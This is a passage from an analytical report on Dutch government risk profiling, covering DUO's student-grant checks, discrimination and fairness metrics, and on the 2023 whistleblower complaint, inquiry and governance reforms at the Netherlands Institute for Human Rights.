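The best Dutch figures on risk profiling come from another scandal. From 2010 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a profile to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile had three criteria, all chosen by people: level of education, age and distance from the parental home. In 2014 DUO found misuse in 3.6 percent of a random sample and in 38.9 percent of the students it picked through its regular process. In 2017 the figures were 3.8 and 35.3 percent. With random checks alone, DUO would have needed roughly ten times as many to find the same number of cases.

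Six Dijkstra and Kathmann cite these figures in support of targeted checks, but note that the profile was only part of the process. The random samples showed no statistical link between misuse and either education or age, though they contained so few cases of misuse that a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Still, those two criteria can hardly explain a tenfold difference, which must come mainly from distance or from the other steps in the selection. Level of education was also the criterion that did clear harm, because it directed DUO's checks at students with a migration background and apparently did not help it find misuse. In 2014, 63.3 percent of students in the two lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2 percent at universities. The minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside more than 61 million euros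 for over 10,000 students.

Opponents of profiling also object to using the hit rate as a measure of success. Enforcement is meant to get people to follow the rules, and a high hit rate does not show that more of them do. The State Commission points out that people outside the profile may take more risks once they realise that nobody checks them. Amnesty wants agencies to show step by step how a prediction leads to less fraud. That demand is reasonable, but the State Commission's objection is so far theoretical. An agency could test it by checking a random sample every year to see whether misuse rises among people outside the profile.

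DUO's results are good evidence that targeted checks can find more misuse than random ones. They do not show that DUO needed this profile, and more than 60 percent of the students it picked in 2014 had done nothing wrong. The State Commission has good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency.

### Whether characteristics linked to origin can be justified

The State Commission and the Institute agree that a profile may not use race directly. Nationality is acceptable only where the law makes it decisive, as with the Schengen rules on travel without border checks. The dispute is over neutral characteristics that correlate with origin, such as postcode or level of education. It split a working group of officials, researchers and campaigners that was drafting a national technical standard for profiling algorithms. The majority held that an agency could in theory justify indirect distinction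 by race. Amnesty, Bits of Freedom and the police-monitoring group Controle Alt Delete replied that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling.

Removing the suspect characteristics does not solve the problem, because other criteria can also correlate with origin. Amnesty gives the examples of spending patterns, housing and missed medical appointments, which can do so because inequality affects every part of life. If any link with origin disqualified a criterion, few criteria could be used. The minority would accept that result, while the majority would weigh the strength of the link against the reason for using the criterion. Distance from the parental home at least has an obvious connection with a grant for living elsewhere. That could count in its favour even if students with a migration background more often live near their parents, but DUO would still have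 to show that random checks could not serve the same purpose.

Experience supports the minority's view. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The service received warnings in 2020 that the algorithm might discriminate, but took no concrete measures in the following years. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate found software errors, outdated data and variables that could stand in for origin, and concluded that the service had not justified using those variables. The service then stopped using the algorithm. DUO had also not properly examined the alternatives to its profile. These cases do not prove that such profiles can never be justified, but they are a good reason not to let agencies judge their own.

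### Whether numbers can detect discrimination

The Institute commissioned a study of this question from Eindhoven University of Technology. For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Hilde Weerts (2026) reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. The study concerns "fairness metrics", which compare an algorithm's results for different groups. One of them, demographic parity, requires the algorithm to select the same proportion of each group. Others compare error rates, such as the false positive rate, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who had done nothing wrong.

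The choice of metric matters because an algorithm can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose one group of 1,000 people contains 50 rule-breakers, another group of the same size contains 100, and an algorithm picks out exactly those 150. It flags no innocent person, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups. But it selects 5 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, so it fails demographic parity. This calculation doesn't establish which metric should count, or whether the agency recorded more violations in the second group because it had checked that group more often.

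Weerts concludes that metrics partly overlap with the legal test but can never replace it, and that metrics and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. A court also has to consider whether the people compared were in a similar situation, whether the aim justified the means and whether a less intrusive method was available. Much depends on what happens after selection, such as how hard a check is on the person concerned and whether they can object effectively. Based on the study, the Institute recommended that agencies combine different disciplines, actively monitor their algorithms and routinely test for discrimination.

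Amnesty draws the harsher conclusion that technical safeguards distract from the underlying injustice and stand in the way of a ban. But without numbers, the parents would have had much less evidence. The statistical comparison in the 2022 inquiry could support a presumption that hardly any of them could have established alone. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann promise too much when they write that a standard method can establish scientifically whether an algorithm discriminates. Their bill is more careful, since it also requires a qualitative test and a weighing of proportionality. Statistics can show that a profile affects one group more than another, and someone with legal authority then has to decide whether the agency had a good enough reason.

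## The complaint against the chair, the inquiry and the succession

On 13 January 2023 four people spoke in confidence to the integrity coordinator of the Ministry of Justice and Security, which manages the Institute's funding. On 20 January they filed a formal complaint through the coordinator about suspected wrongdoing under the whistleblower law. The fullest timeline of the following months is in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (Leijten and Weerwind, 2023), written questions from a Socialist member of parliament with answers from the minister for legal protection.

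The four described a pattern of conduct by the chair that they thought endangered the Institute's public task. According to Commissie Sorgdrager, they reported power tactics instead of the proper use of powers, enforced loyalty, dependence, systematic ignoring and exclusion, abuse of power, intimidation, discrimination and a lack of psychological safety. They also regretted that the Institute had no complaints procedure with adequate safeguards and that they had not been able to raise their concerns effectively. The committee's summary calls Geel only "the person concerned", but a ministry note, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Samenvatting onderzoek bestuurlijke situatie College voor de rechten van de mens* (2024), confirms that the complaint was about the chair.

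On 21 February the ministry promised the complainants an independent inquiry and told them that the law protected them from any disadvantage as a result of their complaint. It took until April to form a committee. Meanwhile, on 3 April, the Advisory Council informed the board members and the ministry that it would support no reappointments until further consultation. It said this would clear the way for a new group of board members, which it thought was in the Institute's interest.

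The committee started work on 13 April under Winnie Sorgdrager, with Aukje Nauta, Tineke Cleiren and Dave Ensberg-Kleijkers as its other members. Parliament heard about the complaint only on 12 May, after reports in the media. The minister explained in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Weerwind, 2023) that he had kept quiet until then to protect people's privacy and let the committee work in peace.

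Geel withdrew temporarily on 7 June. The minister gave illness as the reason and did not link her withdrawal to the complaint. The next day he met the Advisory Council because he was worried about whether the Institute could keep working. The Council asked for an interim chair, the individual board members agreed, and J. Silvis accepted the post. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), Silvis was willing to start helping the following Monday, before the cabinet had dealt with his formal appointment. The ministry was also about to finish appointing several experienced deputy board members, a process it had begun before the crisis.

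### Whether the blocked reappointments punished the complainants

Three of the four complainants were board members waiting for reappointment. On 17 May Leijten therefore asked the minister to acknowledge that the Advisory Council's decision put whistleblowers at a disadvantage, and to have it reversed at once. She thought the Council had known who the complainants were when it made the decision. She also objected that they were losing their positions while the person under investigation remained fully in office.

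Weerwind rejected this account in his answers, which parliament received on 7 July. He said he could not establish a causal link between the complaint and the decision, or say for certain whether the Council had known who the complainants were. He wanted to wait for the committee's findings. He also said he had no power to intervene. Under the Institute's statute, he could not nominate anyone for reappointment without the Council's advice, given in agreement with the Institute, and he thought overruling them would violate the Paris Principles.

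On 29 June, before these answers arrived, Leijten and fellow member of parliament Van Nispen had also proposed a motion, *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Leijten* (2023). They stated that the complainants were still being paid but were no longer allowed to work, and asked the government to let them continue during the inquiry so that cases would not pile up. Delays were already a serious problem, since the Institute had issued only 9 percent of its rulings within six months in 2022. The board was also short of people, with about nine members at the end of that year, the legal minimum.

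A year later, the committee reported its "impression" that the complaint had influenced the decision to put the reappointments on hold. It also found that neither Geel nor the Advisory Council had handled the reappointments with the clarity, care and sensitivity one could expect. This partly supports Leijten's suspicion, but an impression is weaker than a finding and does not establish that anyone meant to punish the complainants. The Council's stated reason is also plausible, because the board had worked badly together for years and the decision applied to every member.

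However, even if the Council meant well, the complainants could still object if it stopped the reappointments because the complaint had made the conflict unmanageable. By Weerwind's own account of the law, nobody may put complainants at a disadvantage because of their complaint. It would help to know whether the Council had planned to replace the board before January 2023. The Institute also had no criteria for reappointment, so nobody could show whether the three would otherwise have kept their seats. Weerwind had said that he needed the committee's findings to answer the question, but the government did not return to it in its formal response to the inquiry.

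### The committee's findings about Geel

The committee had to establish the facts of the complaint and consider what might restore working relations. It studied documents and correspondence and interviewed more than fifty people, including current and former board members, members of the Advisory Council, staff and ministry officials. It spoke to the complainants separately because they had not all had the same experiences, and consulted experts on subjects such as discrimination. It went through the accusations with Geel, and she and the complainants could respond to parts of the draft.

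The committee concluded that there had been no wrongdoing as defined by the whistleblower law. The law requires harm to the public interest that goes beyond a personal dispute, and either a pattern of conduct or a single abuse serious enough to affect the public interest. The committee found no pattern across all the alleged conduct and did not think the public interest was affected.

The committee then judged each accusation separately. It found the accusation of a pattern of discrimination unfounded, and those of abuse of power, enforcing loyalty and creating dependence insufficiently founded. It found the accusations of power tactics and a feeling of psychological unsafety partly founded. It fully upheld one accusation, that of a pattern of systematically ignoring and excluding people. It published no separate verdict on intimidation.

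The committee also concluded that Geel had not acted competently enough as an administrator, though this applied only to the conduct it had confirmed, not to all her work as chair. It found that she had not shown inclusive leadership. She had shown two of the complainants little sensitivity, empathy or understanding, had not raised implicit prejudices for open discussion, and had not corrected "micro-aggressive" behaviour by board members. This finding is compatible with the one on discrimination because it covers her response to other people's behaviour as well as her own treatment of people. The criticism is still painful because she had written in the Institute's annual report that everyone should learn to recognise prejudice in behaviour.

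The committee held more than fifty interviews, so its findings rest on more than the word of four people. Some interviewees had asked to speak to the committee, though, and in a divided organisation they may well have had strong views. The larger problem is that the summary describes no incidents, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often Geel excluded people or how serious the consequences were. The summary also leaves out her defence. The committee attached written responses from Geel and the complainants to the full report, which the ministry kept confidential.

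### The responsibility of others

Geel had inherited the conflict without proper warning. According to the committee, staff had felt unsafe dealing with board members before she arrived. The board members talked about each other instead of with each other, had no shared view of how to govern together, and claimed more independence than the committee thought justified. In its view, the whole board, past and present, had failed to change this culture, including Geel as chair.

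The Advisory Council had too little information and few means of doing its job. Its chair and the three members who sat on it because of their office knew more than the other members. According to the committee, the Council sometimes intervened rightly and sometimes wrongly, and did not always take responsibility when it should have.

The committee also thought that the ministry could and should have acted on earlier signs of trouble, and that the Paris Principles did not prevent this. *Evaluatie College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Van Dijk, Dijkzeul and De Baaij, 2025) reports that Dekker, a former director of the Institute, disagreed. He argued that direct political involvement in a human rights institution was taboo and that the ministry had been right to stay out. He has a point about political interference, and it applies to Weerwind's refusal to overrule the Advisory Council, since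 a minister who decides who stays on the board can influence what the Institute does. But asking the chair what she was doing about a conflict would not have interfered with any investigation or ruling. The ministry had received several signs of tension, and it later wrote that, with hindsight, it could have raised them in its regular contacts with the Institute.

The committee found that once the integrity coordinator had classified the complaint as suspected wrongdoing, it was too late for measures to improve relations. The coordinator had also combined four people's experiences in one document, so nobody could see who had reported what. The committee would have preferred four separate complaints and thought the joint one had made the inquiry more time-consuming.

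### Publication and the end of Geel's chairmanship

The inquiry took almost fifteen months. On 9 July 2024 the state secretary, T.H.D. Struycken, sent parliament the committee's summary but withheld the full report (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024). He later explained that the committee had promised witnesses confidentiality, and that readers of the full text could work out who had been involved in which situation. He also feared that releasing it would make people less willing to cooperate with future inquiries. In October he told parliament that he had decided on a request to release the report under the open government act, but did not say what he had decided (Struycken, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024). Four months later he was still treating the full report as confidential.

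The government responded formally on 21 February 2025, in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). Struycken wrote, without giving details, that agreements with the complainants and the chair would allow the Institute and the people involved to enter a new phase. He also reported that the Institute had advertised for a new chair, so Geel was evidently not coming back.

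It is unclear when and how Geel's chairmanship formally ended. The ministry's letters give no date, but it was over by 1 September 2025, when her successor took office. The letters also contain no public response from Geel to the findings and no information about her work since.

### New rules, an evaluation and a new chair

The committee recommended that the Institute separate judging from advising and assign each board member to one of the two. This would let the Institute recruit people for the skills each job required and reconsider how far board members who commissioned research should involve themselves in the staff's work. These reasons were more practical than the main objection to combining the two jobs, which had been that a campaigner might not judge impartially. The committee also wanted the chair and two vice-chairs to run the Institute as a small executive board. It recommended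 yearly performance interviews, an outside committee for selecting board members and written criteria for reappointing them. It also asked for an investigation into how to supervise the Institute, a role that the Advisory Council had sometimes felt pushed into although the law did not assign it.

The Institute adopted new governing rules on 17 February 2025. They introduced the executive board, strengthened the Advisory Council's role and clarified the chair's authority over other board members. They also distinguished more sharply between members who judge and members who advise. Rijkaart noted that this reversed the Institute's position of 2022, when it had not wanted a strict separation. Previously, its board members had only agreed that anyone involved in particular rulings would stay out of research and advice on the same issues.

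It is still hard to say whether the new rules work, because the evaluation that might have examined this did not do so. Van Dijk and colleagues, of KWINK Groep, had begun a regular evaluation of the Institute's work from 2017 to 2022 when the complaint came to light. In a survey of the Institute and the ministries, many of the more than 35 respondents mentioned tensions among board members and between the board and the staff. The researchers wanted to investigate these tensions, since ignoring them would mean studying a "theoretical" world. The ministries suspended the evaluation in mid-2023 so that Sorgdrager's committee could do its work. When the evaluation resumed in early 2025, the ministries left internal governance out of the in-depth part because it overlapped with her inquiry.

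The evaluation, completed in May 2025, is therefore more informative about the Institute's output. The staff had kept working and publishing despite the conflict, and the researchers considered the Institute's independence secure. They were more critical of its high staff turnover and its advice, which they sometimes found too cautious. In 2022, the only full calendar year in which Geel led the Institute, it issued 160 rulings, and 74 percent of its findings of discrimination led to measures, down from 88 percent the year before. The backlog of cases had built up since 2020, before she arrived, and the Institute has since extended its target from six months to nine. After she withdrew, the Institute also became responsible in April 2024 for monitoring the prevention of torture and ill-treatment, and later that year it became one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the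 European AI Act.

In its reply, *Reactie op zbo-evaluatie 2017-2022*, the Institute calls the events of 2023 an "administrative impasse". Interior minister Rijkaart responded on 26 September 2025 to the evaluation and to two the Institute had carried out itself. He largely shared their positive view of the Institute, but noted that its review of its founding statute did not explicitly address certain aspects of governance. In the foreword to that review, dated December 2022, a month before the four people complained, the Institute had described the organisation as equal to its task. The ministries promised to update their working agreements with the Institute and to assess later whether it needed further measures.

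By then the Institute had a new chair, Rick Lawson. The government appointed him on 30 June 2025, and he started on 1 September. Lawson was professor of European law at Leiden and a former dean of its law school, whereas Geel had needed an exemption from the legal requirements for the post. He kept an unpaid zero-hours appointment at the faculty. In Universiteit Leiden's *Rick Lawson appointed new president of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2025), he said that discussions about human rights could become heated and that the Institute's challenge was to play an authoritative role in them.
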